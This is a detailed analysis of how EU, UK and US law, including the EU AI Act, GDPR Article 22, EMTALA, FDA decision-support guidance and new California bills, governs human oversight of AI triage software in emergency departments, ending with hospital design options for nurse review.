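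The guidelines won't be binding even in their final form, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably use them as a starting point. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

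### When a check-in kiosk becomes high-risk

Suppose a hospital installs a kiosk that takes the man's name and his complaint, "indigestion", and adds him to the end of the queue for the nurse. Point 5(d) doesn't cover this kiosk. It may not count as AI, because the Act applies only to systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes this definition.

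A year later, an update adds an AI model that uses the complaint to move some patients up the queue. The kiosk is now high-risk, although the screen looks the same and the software makes no diagnosis. The table applies the European Commission's examples to functions a kiosk might have.

| What the AI in the kiosk does | Likely status under point 5(d) |
|---|---|
| Confirms who the patient is | Outside |
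| Schedules an appointment | Outside |
| Writes down the complaint as the patient speaks | Outside |
| Flags an unfinished form | Outside, or exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Puts waiting patients in order of urgency | High-risk |

A function outside point 5(d) can still be high-risk for another reason. For example, a camera that recognises everyone who walks into the waiting room could fall under the separate rules on biometric identification. Checking a patient's face against their identity card is not high-risk, because Annex III excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

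A vendor can't avoid the high-risk class by selling check-in and ranking as two programs. If their joint output materially influences a decision about a patient, the Commission treats them as one system. A check-in program that turns the man's own words into "indigestion" and passes that wording to a ranking program is therefore part of a high-risk system. This makes sense because the wording of the complaint can change his triage level. A program that only books follow-up appointments can stay outside the high-risk class if it is genuinely separate.

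The line between recording and evaluating is less clear. The Commission places software outside point 5(d) if it transcribes an emergency call and picks out keywords, but inside if it analyses the call for signs of a life-threatening emergency to help the call-taker. By the same logic, a kiosk could record "indigestion, and I've come out in a sweat" without being high-risk, but not if it marked the sweating as a danger sign. This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because a nurse who sees only the keywords is already relying on the software to select the words that matter.

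Osborne Clarke warns that an organisation that changes a tool's purpose may take on the developer's obligations. This could happen to a hospital that bought an AI history-taking tool and then used its summaries to rank the queue automatically.

### Adding a human reviewer does not change the class

A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, and a tool for ranking emergency patients has the same purpose whether or not a nurse reviews the ranking. In its draft, the European Commission therefore rejects the argument that a triage tool is low-risk because a nurse always makes the final decision. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classed as high-risk.

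One of the Commission's examples is software that monitors emergency calls waiting in a queue and alerts a call-taker when one sounds life-threatening. The software is high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do. The same would be true of a tool that recommends an acuity level to a nurse who is free to choose another.

If human review did change a system's risk class, a vendor could escape the rules on accuracy, data quality and record-keeping by adding a "confirm" button. The nurse who presses it would then be the only remaining safeguard, and she may be prone to automation bias.

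The Act classes both a tool that advises a nurse and one that acts alone as high-risk, which doesn't prohibit either. It requires oversight to match a system's risks and level of autonomy, so the tool that acts alone needs stronger safeguards. This partly answers a vendor who might object that the advisory tool is safer and shouldn't be in the same class.

### Exemptions for minor tasks

A system on the Annex III list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it does one of four limited kinds of task and doesn't materially influence the decision. The European Commission wants regulators to interpret these exemptions narrowly, and most triage recommendations would not qualify for any of them.

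*Narrow procedural tasks* include turning free text into structured data and detecting duplicate records. Scoring or ranking the data does not qualify. The Commission also mentions flagging incomplete forms so that someone can complete them. A kiosk could probably alert staff that a patient had stopped halfway through the form, but not estimate how likely the patient was to be confused.

*Improving a completed human activity* means refining a result without materially changing it. Suppose software checks the nurse's entry after she has given the man a 3. Pointing out that she typed his pulse as 960 would count as an improvement, but proposing a 2 would not. A tool that only looked for urgent patients whom nurses had missed would therefore be high-risk, although this might be one of the safest uses of triage software.

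The exemption for *detecting decision-making patterns* lets a hospital use software to review completed triage decisions, for instance to see whether night staff rate chest pain differently from day staff. The software can't propose triage levels for patients who are still waiting. If it evaluates individual nurses, it loses the exemption and may also fall under Annex III's rules on monitoring workers.

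*Preparatory tasks* include finding the relevant page of the triage handbook. In one of the Commission's examples, software shows rescuers the locations and body temperatures of casualties. The software is exempt because it doesn't use these facts to decide who needs help first. A specific recommendation about a patient can't count as preparation.

None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, and the Commission includes predictions about health. Estimating a 2% risk that the man will need critical care is almost certainly profiling, although displaying his pulse is not. This alone would rule out an exemption for software that works like TriageGO.

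Vendors decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasons before they sell the system. They must also register the system and show the documents to regulators on request. A hospital that buys a tool sold as exempt could sensibly ask to see the documents too. The exemptions don't apply to systems that are high-risk under the medical device rule.

### Five abilities and three minutes

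Article 14(4) of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its human overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". This duty falls mainly on the developer, who must supply a system that people can oversee. A triage nurse may have three minutes for a patient. If the history and vital signs take two and a half, she has 30 seconds left for the software.

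The overseer must understand what the software can and can't do, and be able to notice when it malfunctions. She can't learn this in thirty seconds, so she has to know before her shift that, for example, the software has no record of a patient sweating unless someone enters it. She may notice a single absurd result, such as a level 5 for a man who can't breathe, but she is much less likely to notice that the software has been rating slightly too many people as level 3 for several days.

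The Act names automation bias and asks overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness is a low standard, since wrong suggestions misled even the doctors trained in AI in Pakistan. An on-screen warning might satisfy a careless reading of this duty without changing what the nurse does.

She must be able to **interpret the output**. The software's 3 may not mean quite the same as an ESI 3. A short reason such as "normal vital signs, no heart disease on record" shows her what information the software used, so she can compare it with the man in front of her. She probably wouldn't read a page of statistics, which would take up her 30 seconds.

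The overseer must be able to **disregard or reverse the output** "in any particular situation". For the man with indigestion, this means the nurse can immediately change his triage level from 3 to 2. If the nurse is the designated overseer, a system would be hard to reconcile with this rule if it locked the level until a supervisor approved the change, or if it let her change the level on the screen but left his place in the queue unchanged.

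The overseer must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. For a triage program, a safe state requires keeping the waiting list, so that patients hold their places while nurses take over by hand. This also requires nurses who can still triage without the program. It may be better for the nurse in charge to have the power to stop the program, since doing so affects everyone in the waiting room.

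None of the five abilities requires a nurse to approve each triage level before it takes effect. A hospital could comply with a human on the loop if that person could notice problems and step in quickly enough. The fifth paragraph of the same article supports this reading. It normally forbids anyone to act on a remote biometric identification match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but lawmakers included no such rule for triage.

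### What the hospital must do, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Nurses in the Kaiser dispute said they lacked authority when managers marked them down for overrides. A European hospital that punished reasonable overrides would struggle to show that its nurses had this authority. If it gave them full authority but no time, it would arguably fail to provide the necessary support.

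The hospital must also use the system according to its instructions, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. To the extent that the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the kiosk's list of complaints offers "indigestion" but nothing closer to "discomfort in my chest or upper stomach", the hospital may be responsible for improving the list.

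If staff have reason to think that the software endangers patients even when they use it as instructed, the hospital must suspend it and inform the vendor or distributor and the regulator. After a serious incident, the hospital must inform the vendor immediately, and then the regulator. Before introducing the software, the hospital must tell the affected workers and their representatives. If the software falls under Annex III and helps make decisions about patients, they also have a right to know.

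Before first using an Annex III system, public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires this assessment to identify the groups likely to be affected, the harms they could suffer, the arrangements for human oversight, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. If a kiosk is available in only one language, people who can't read that language are an obvious group to consider. The Commission published a draft template for the assessment on 16 November 2026, and hospitals can comment on it until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

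These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. The bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

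The unresolved question about medical devices therefore affects what hospitals must do and by when. If a triage tool falls only under the medical device rule, the hospital gets eight more months to comply. It also would not have to assess effects on fundamental rights or inform patients under the AI Act, because those duties apply only to Annex III systems. It would be odd for a hospital to owe patients less information about software that assesses their health than about software that only sorts the queue. That is a good reason for the Commission to state clearly in its final guidelines that both rules apply.

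### When a decision is automated although a nurse signs it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An acuity level has no legal effect, but it can determine whether someone having a heart attack waits ten minutes or an hour. In their 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities cited decisions that affect access to health services as an example of decisions with a significant effect.

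Under those guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human check. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant information. If a nurse routinely confirms the software's triage levels without any real influence on them, the decisions still count as solely automated.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

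The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the lender's refusal were the only step that counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. A triage nurse may be in much the same position as the lender, because she can tell the man that the software gave him a 3 but perhaps cannot tell him why.

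By analogy with the SCHUFA credit-scoring case, a software-generated acuity level could count as an automated decision if nurses almost always follow it. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas a hospital usually controls both the software's use and the nurse's decision. The nurse also examines the patient, while a lender that relies on scores makes no comparable check of the applicant.

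A high agreement rate doesn't by itself show whether nurses are making decisions, because careful nurses also tend to agree with good software. A regulator would learn more from cases in which the patient's appearance contradicted the software, such as sweating patients rated 3. If nurses regularly moved these patients to 2, they were making decisions, but if they confirmed the 3 for nearly all of them, they were signing with little judgment of their own.

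Article 22 has exceptions, but they are narrower for decisions that use health data. A hospital may leave such a decision entirely to software only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in either case. The GDPR separately allows hospitals to process health data to provide care or to save the life of someone who can't consent. Those permissions let a hospital record an unconscious patient's pulse, but they don't let software alone decide how urgent the case is.

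Consent is a weak basis in an emergency because patients must give it freely and know what they are agreeing to. Patients with chest or stomach pain are unlikely to read a privacy notice carefully. They may also fear that refusing will put them at the back of the queue, and if it would, their consent isn't free. Patients who are newly confused can't give valid consent, and their confusion may be the reason they are a level 2. A hospital could make consent more credible by offering a nurse with no extra wait, but it would then need enough nurses to see everyone who refused, as well as another arrangement for patients who couldn't answer.

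The United Kingdom, where hospitals already use many of these kiosks, is outside the AI Act and has changed its own version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This changes little for triage, because decisions that use health data still need explicit consent, or a contract or law combined with a substantial public interest. The British rule defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the EU's does, as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. A nurse who confirms the priority a kiosk assigns without looking at the patient probably wouldn't count as meaningfully involved.

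### Can the organisation be the overseer?

*Regulating AI-Driven Triage* (2026) argues that oversight must be organisational because nobody can verify every output. Whether this is true depends on what counts as verifying an output. A nurse can't recalculate the man's 24% chance of admission or know at the desk whether his triage level of 3 will prove correct. But she can see whether he is sweating, and nurses in most emergency departments already look at every patient they triage. So a hospital can still have a person check each patient.

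The argument is much stronger for errors that form a pattern. Suppose software wrongly gives a 3 to one patient in 200. A nurse who triages 40 patients a shift will meet one such error every five shifts on average, and may never learn that it was an error. A hospital that sees 200 patients a day will have about 365 in a year. A reviewer might find a pattern that even a vigilant nurse could not see alone, such as that 100 of those patients had typed "indigestion", and the hospital could then correct the problem for later patients.

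The AI Act fits this view fairly well. It requires the hospital to monitor the system, keep logs and assign competent staff, but lets it decide how to organise its resources to carry out the oversight measures the vendor specifies. Since it doesn't require a nurse to approve each triage level, a hospital could put much of its effort into finding patterns of error.

Article 22 of the GDPR is the main legal obstacle to relying on organisational oversight alone. Unless a patient has validly consented or a suitable law authorises the automated decision, somebody has to consider the patient's case and be able to change the result. A monthly audit may show that the software is accurate, but it doesn't involve a person in each decision, and it would reveal a missed heart attack too late to help the patient.

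## What does United States law require?

No American law sets a general rule on AI triage. Hospitals have to work out what humans must do from laws on emergency treatment, medical devices and professional licensing, most of which lawmakers wrote for other purposes. Federal law requires a qualified person to examine each emergency patient, but does not specify who sets the acuity level beforehand. State law largely determines whether a clinician must set it, and California will probably require a clinician to do so from January 2027.

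### The examination that comes after triage

Congress passed the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) in 1986 to stop hospitals from turning away emergency patients who couldn't pay. It applies to hospitals that have an emergency department and take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, which means nearly all of them. Anyone who comes to the department and asks for care must get a "medical screening examination" to find out whether they have an emergency medical condition. If they do, the hospital must stabilise them or arrange a suitable transfer.

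The Act doesn't specify who performs this examination, but a federal regulation requires that it be performed by an individual whom the hospital's bylaws or rules designate as qualified. Hospitals usually designate doctors, and often nurse practitioners or physician assistants, while some designate specially trained nurses. Software isn't an individual in this sense, so it can advise the examiner but can't perform the examination.

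Triage doesn't count as the screening examination. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that enforces EMTALA, tells its inspectors that triage only determines the order in which patients are seen. Whether software or a careful nurse gives the man with indigestion a 3, the hospital must still give him a screening examination. EMTALA therefore doesn't stop a hospital from letting software rank the queue, as long as a qualified person examines everyone in it.

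United States law makes it risky for software to send people away. The English kiosk that can redirect patients to a pharmacy would be hard to use in an American emergency department, because a man who went home with antacids on its advice would have left without the examination he was legally owed.

A long enough wait can also break the law. In *Correa v. Hospital San Francisco* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a hospital in Puerto Rico that had given a woman with chest pain a number and left her to wait. She went elsewhere and died. The court held that such a delay can amount to refusing the examination. A hospital could face the same claim if its software left a sweating man with chest discomfort at the back of the queue for hours, and arguing that the software chose his place would be a weak defense.

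A single wrong triage level is less likely to breach EMTALA, because courts generally ask whether the hospital gave a patient its usual screening, not whether it reached the right diagnosis. The man's family would more likely sue for malpractice under state law.

### The four criteria for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support software from regulation as a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA (2026) interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. The table applies the criteria to a program that recommends an acuity level to a nurse based on the patient's complaint, medical history and one set of vital signs.

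| What exempt software must do | Does the triage program qualify? |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Probably, since routine vital signs taken once are generally not a "pattern" |
| Display or analyse medical information | Probably |
| Support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Doubtful, if it gives a single level |
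| Let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it | Almost certainly not, because the decision is urgent |

Small changes to the program can change which criteria it meets. If a sensor tracked the man's pulse continuously in the waiting room, the program would also fail the first criterion. In one FDA example, software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to spot patients who are getting worse counts as a device.

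The third criterion is in doubt because the FDA considers software to fail it if the software gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output instead of options. Since January, the agency has chosen not to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy would not clearly cover the man with indigestion, because competent nurses could give him a 2 or a 3.

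The fourth criterion explains why the exemption exists. If a nurse can check how the software reached its recommendation, her judgement protects the patient, and the FDA has less need to examine the software. The agency recommends giving her a plain-language account of the software's inputs, method, underlying data and test results. It also recommends showing her relevant facts about the patient and noting any that are missing. For the man, "medication list not available" might be the most useful line on the screen, since a beta blocker could be hiding a faster pulse.

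The FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It also says that urgency worsens automation bias, which it says includes failing to act because no alert appeared.

In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley objects that the FDA supports that last argument with a single paper from 2004. The objection has some merit, since the pathology experiment described earlier gave only mixed support for the idea that time pressure makes automation bias worse. But the FDA's argument about time doesn't depend on bias, because a nurse with thirty seconds to spare can't assess how a model was tested, even if she is sceptical of it.

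### Can software for urgent decisions avoid device regulation?

Lawyers read the January guidance in different ways. Under the previous version, from 2022, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion, but the FDA has now removed time pressure and automation bias from its discussion of that criterion. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), concluded that this widens the range of software for clinicians that does not count as a medical device. On that reading, a vendor of triage software might hope to avoid regulation by explaining the software's recommendations well.

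Other firms think that little has changed for urgent software. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the limitation to the fourth criterion, leaving its overall approach unchanged. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* also concludes that software for time-critical decisions is still subject to device regulation. In *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026), the firm Polsinelli more cautiously describes such software as at higher risk of being a device. It also noticed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions under the third criterion and wondered whether it was an oversight.

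The text supports the stricter reading. Software must meet all four criteria, so a restriction moved from the third to the fourth still applies. The correction of 29 January deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to match the earlier update, but kept the statement that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion.

The FDA's examples also distinguish urgent decisions from less urgent ones. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can avoid enforcement, unless it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. So can software that chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain, unless the pain comes from an injury that may need immediate treatment. The agency also lists an alarm for stroke or sepsis as a device, along with an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre. A program that decides whether a man with chest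 discomfort can wait an hour belongs with these devices.

The nurse has to act on each triage rating within minutes, and before a patient is rated, nobody knows whether that patient can wait. The software's purpose is to find the urgent cases, even if most of the patients it rates aren't urgent. These facts weigh against the argument a vendor could make that most triage recommendations aren't "time-critical" because most emergency patients can safely wait. The FDA hasn't defined the term, as Covington notes.

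The vendor's better argument is that the 2016 law doesn't mention urgency. The fourth criterion concerns whether software is *intended* to let a professional review its reasoning, and the FDA inferred that such a review is unrealistic when time is short. The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and since 2024 federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. A court could therefore disagree with the FDA, but relying on that would be a considerable risk for a vendor.

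If triage software is a medical device, its maker answers to the FDA and often needs the agency's permission before selling it. Device status does not itself require a nurse to approve the output. Clinician review is a condition for avoiding regulation, and the FDA could in principle authorise triage software that acts alone if the evidence were good enough. In the EU, by contrast, the software stays high-risk even if a nurse reviews its output.

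The exemption also covers only advice to health professionals, including registered nurses, and not advice to patients. A kiosk that tells the man to wait or go to a pharmacy therefore performs a device function, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk tools for patients. Congress separately exempted software for administrative support, including admissions and appointment schedules, so a kiosk that only records his name and arrival needs no FDA review.

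### California's new limit on AI doing licensed work

California's legislature passed two bills on clinical AI in August 2026, both backed by the California Nurses Association. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September.

California's AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), covers AI that aids decisions about the "timing of care, diagnosis, or treatment", which clearly includes triage recommendations. Hospitals must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when such AI informs a patient's care.

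The April draft of the bill was stricter. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) records that it would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on software, and that a professional used independent judgement when reviewing and approving decisions based on software. That would have come close to requiring a human in the loop for every acuity level. By July the sponsors had replaced this requirement with the duty to take reasonable steps. The California Hospital Association had opposed the bill in March, but its *Bill Tracker* (2026) lists the association's final position as neutral.

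Descriptions of the law can make this part sound stronger than it is. For example, the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents it under a heading about doctors making "the final call". But it isn't clear that a hospital breaks this duty if a nurse who is able to use her judgement confirms every triage score of 3 without looking up.

The law's ban on replacing licensed staff is firmer. A hospital may not use AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. California's hospital staffing rules already require emergency departments to assign a registered nurse to triage and to have that nurse immediately available when patients arrive. Together, these rules probably prevent California emergency departments from letting software set acuity levels by itself.

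AB 1979 also forbids using AI to direct or guide unlicensed staff in work that requires a licence, so the hospital couldn't avoid the ban by having a receptionist set the man's triage level from instructions on a screen. The law doesn't cover booking, reminders or documentation that involves no professional judgement.

It is less clear how the ban applies when a nurse watches the software and can step in, because AB 1979 doesn't define "independently". If the man waits as a level 3 unless somebody notices a problem, the software has arguably performed triage on its own. If a nurse confirms his level with one click, a hospital would argue that the software hasn't, even if she barely looked at him. The licensing boards may have to decide how much she needs to do. They can seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence, but AB 1979 sets no specific penalty for a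 hospital that merely fails to take reasonable steps.

Another new law, SB 503, should help hospitals judge the tools they buy. Reed Smith explains that developers will have to document how they tested a system, what kinds of data they trained it on and any foreseeable risk of bias. Developers and hospitals must both take reasonable steps to reduce that bias.

### The override bill that Newsom vetoed

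AB 2575, the bill mentioned earlier, would have protected California clinicians from retaliation for overriding the software. It also dealt with what happens to a nurse who fails to disagree with the software.

The version of the bill that reached the governor, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), barred employers from punishing a worker "based solely on" overriding decision support or relying on it. Under that version, a manager could not have punished the nurse just for changing the man's 3 to a 2, or for accepting the 3. The nurse would still have had to meet the usual standard of care and follow her employer's procedures, except any that required her to defer to the software.

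The bill also dealt with lawsuits. Suppose again that the nurse confirms the software's incorrect score of 3 and the man has a heart attack while he waits. The vendor might argue that her failure to override the score was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the vendor's error and the harm. If that argument succeeded, the vendor would owe nothing. AB 2575 would have barred developers and hospitals from using this argument, but they could still have asked the court to assign part of the blame to the nurse and to consider any warnings they had given about the software's limits.

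California already prevents defendants from claiming that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026). After the veto, a vendor can still try to shift all the blame to the nurse. That argument may fail, because a court may well find that an overworked nurse's failure to catch an error was entirely foreseeable.

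Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, argued that employers press health workers to defer to opaque or biased systems, and that the workers then risk being blamed when the advice is wrong. National Nurses United (2026) also said the bill would stop companies from using health workers as scapegoats. The clause on lawsuits directly addressed this problem, which is known as the "moral crumple zone".

A coalition that included the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, opposed the bill. It warned in a letter of 18 August, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (California Hospital Association, 2026), that health workers would gain "unrestrained authority" to override software without supervision and could ignore potentially life-saving information. The coalition said hospitals that responded to a bad override with discipline or peer review would risk being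 sued. It also objected to the cost of disclosing details about each tool, especially for hospitals that serve poor patients.

Legislators amended the bill three more times after the letter, and the version they passed met some of these objections. It contained no disclosure duties and didn't give nurses unrestrained authority. If a nurse saw that the man was grey and sweating and still changed a correct 2 to a 3, her hospital could have disciplined her for poor care.

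The hospitals' worry about discipline is harder to dismiss, because the nurse's override of the software would often be the main evidence of poor care. The nurse could say her manager punished her for disagreeing with the software, while the manager could say he punished her for endangering a patient. Under the bill, California's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide the real reason.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom vetoed the bill because the commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise. Under the bill, the commissioner did not have to rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care, but in practice it would be difficult to tell a pretext from a genuine safety concern without looking at the care. He didn't mention the clause on lawsuits in his veto message.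 That clause did not involve the commissioner and could have worked without the rest of the bill.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss workers. If a program flagged a nurse for overriding automated triage decisions too often, a person would have to review the case before the hospital punished her, but that person could still agree with the program. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for, but that the state's labour federation still wants stronger rules on human oversight in healthcare. For now, nurses who want specific protection for overrides must rely mainly on their union contracts.

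### Who may be called a nurse

Washington State has taken a narrower approach with House Bill 2155, which reserves nursing titles for humans, so a company can't market a triage chatbot there as a "registered nurse". This protects patients from one kind of deception. A man who believes a nurse has assessed his indigestion may stop worrying about it and be less likely to return to the desk when he feels worse.

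Under a rule about titles, the same chatbot could still ask the same questions if it were called a "triage assistant". Other laws would determine whether it could also set the patient's triage level.

### Why insurance denials are easier to regulate

Several states require a person to make one kind of healthcare decision, an insurer's refusal to pay. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, using independent judgement and not relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Colorado also requires human review of denials. When Governor Newsom signed California's law limiting AI in coverage decisions, Pluribus News reported that the state was among the first to set such limits.

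These insurance laws address the same danger as a rule on triage would, that a person will sign whatever the software proposes. California generally gives insurers five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, long enough for a doctor to read the records and call a colleague, while a triage nurse has only a few minutes. Waiting for an insurer can also harm patients, but an extra hour usually doesn't, whereas an hour's wait for a triage nurse can leave someone having a heart attack without a triage level.

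The insurance laws also tend to require human involvement only when an insurer denies a request. An insurer can let software approve a scan immediately and send doubtful cases to a doctor. A hospital could similarly let software move patients up to level 2 immediately and leave lower ratings to a nurse. The comparison is imperfect because moving one patient up the triage queue delays others, whereas approving one patient's scan usually doesn't.

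## How can a hospital make the human check effective?

The law leaves hospitals a lot of freedom in how nurses check triage software, and their choice affects how many errors the nurses catch. A hospital can use one or more of the five arrangements below.

| Arrangement | Error it prevents | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse rates the patient, then sees the software's level | She copies a wrong recommendation | She sticks to her own wrong level |
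| The nurse sees the recommendation before she rates | She overlooks a fact in the record | She copies a wrong recommendation |
| The software can raise the urgency but not lower it | A patient waits because the nurse missed a danger | Too many patients join the urgent queue |
| A person reviews only uncertain or conflicting cases | Doubtful cases get too little attention | Nobody checks a confident error |
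| The patient can ask for a person at any point | A misunderstood or worsening patient gets no second look | Staff rely on patients who don't know they are in danger |

### Who rates first?

If the nurse rates the man with indigestion before the software's level appears, she has to look at him to choose a level. She notices that he is sweating and enters a 2, so she already has a reason to disagree when the software's 3 appears. If she sees the 3 first, she needs a reason to override it while other patients wait.

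Experiments outside triage give some support both to having people judge a case before they see the AI's advice and to showing them the advice first. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers received AI advice that was misleading in half the cases. Those who made their own judgement first were less easily misled. But in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on final diagnoses and next steps than those who saw it second, though overall scores did not differ significantly.

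The quality of the advice probably explains much of the difference. The AI in the clinicians' trial scored 87% alone, so moving towards its answer usually helped. A hospital that doesn't yet know how often its software is wrong has good reason to let the nurse rate the patient first. Patients may prefer this too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when physicians in imaginary consultations formed their own view before looking at its output.

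The software shouldn't receive the nurse's triage level either, because it may repeat her opinion and she may mistake that for confirmation. Although the AI in the clinicians' trial was told to reason independently, its output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it gave the second opinion, compared with 3% when it went first, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*.

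Showing clinicians the recommendation first can be very harmful when the recommendation is wrong. In a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut radiologists' correct ratings from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, depending on experience. But clinicians don't always defer to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from AI than one from a person.

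The wording of the system's advice also matters. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, cites a study in which people agreed more often with instructions than with neutrally worded information. A message such as "Normal vital signs, no heart disease on record: suggests level 3" may therefore make it easier for the nurse to judge independently than "Assign level 3".

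### Software that can only raise the urgency

Under this rule, the patient gets the more urgent of the two levels. Suppose again that 20 of 100 arrivals are urgent, and that a nurse catches 15 of them and overtriages 12 of the other 80. If the software does equally well and its errors are unrelated to hers, both will miss only about one urgent patient. But at least one of them will overtriage about 22 people, and the urgent queue will grow from 27 to about 41. The benefit is smaller if the nurse and the software tend to miss the same patients.

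In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated clinicians who accepted advice only when it raised a patient's urgency. On records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, clinicians' own triage levels predicted death or intensive care with an AUC of 0.772. Accepting advice in this way raised the AUC to 0.796, compared with 0.868 for the software alone. The gain was probably small partly because the simulated clinicians accepted only a fifth of the warnings about patients with no obvious risk factor, such as old age.

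The same one-way rule made predictions worse in another of their simulations, which predicted who would return to the emergency department within 30 days of leaving. The clinicians scored 0.905 and the software 0.814, and accepting the software's warnings lowered the clinicians' score to 0.814. A hospital should therefore confirm that the software is at least as good as its nurses before letting it raise triage levels automatically.

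A nurse who checks only the software's high ratings can catch patients rated too urgent but will miss urgent patients given lower ratings, which is the more dangerous error. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), an outpatient simulation, recommends that a senior nurse confirm every "critical" or "high" rating before the patient joins the queue. This check would not have caught the one critical case the software missed in that simulation, because the software rated it "medium". Waiting for confirmation could also delay the sickest patients.

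### Reviewing 24 patients instead of 200

Suppose a department has 200 arrivals a day and a nurse needs three minutes to review each rating. Three minutes is the low end of the time Mao and colleagues give for a whole triage assessment. Reviewing every rating takes 600 minutes a day. If the software flags 12% of patients as uncertain and the nurse reviews only those 24, the reviews take 72 minutes. The 528 minutes saved would be enough for 176 three-minute rechecks in the waiting room.

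The cost depends on how many dangerous errors are among the flagged cases:

errors left = errors never flagged + flagged errors the nurse fails to correct

Suppose the software makes ten dangerous errors a day and the nurse corrects 80% of those she reviews. If she reviews every patient, two errors remain. If she reviews only flagged patients, and six of the ten errors are among them, she corrects about five and about five remain. Even a perfect reviewer would leave four, because she would never see those patients.

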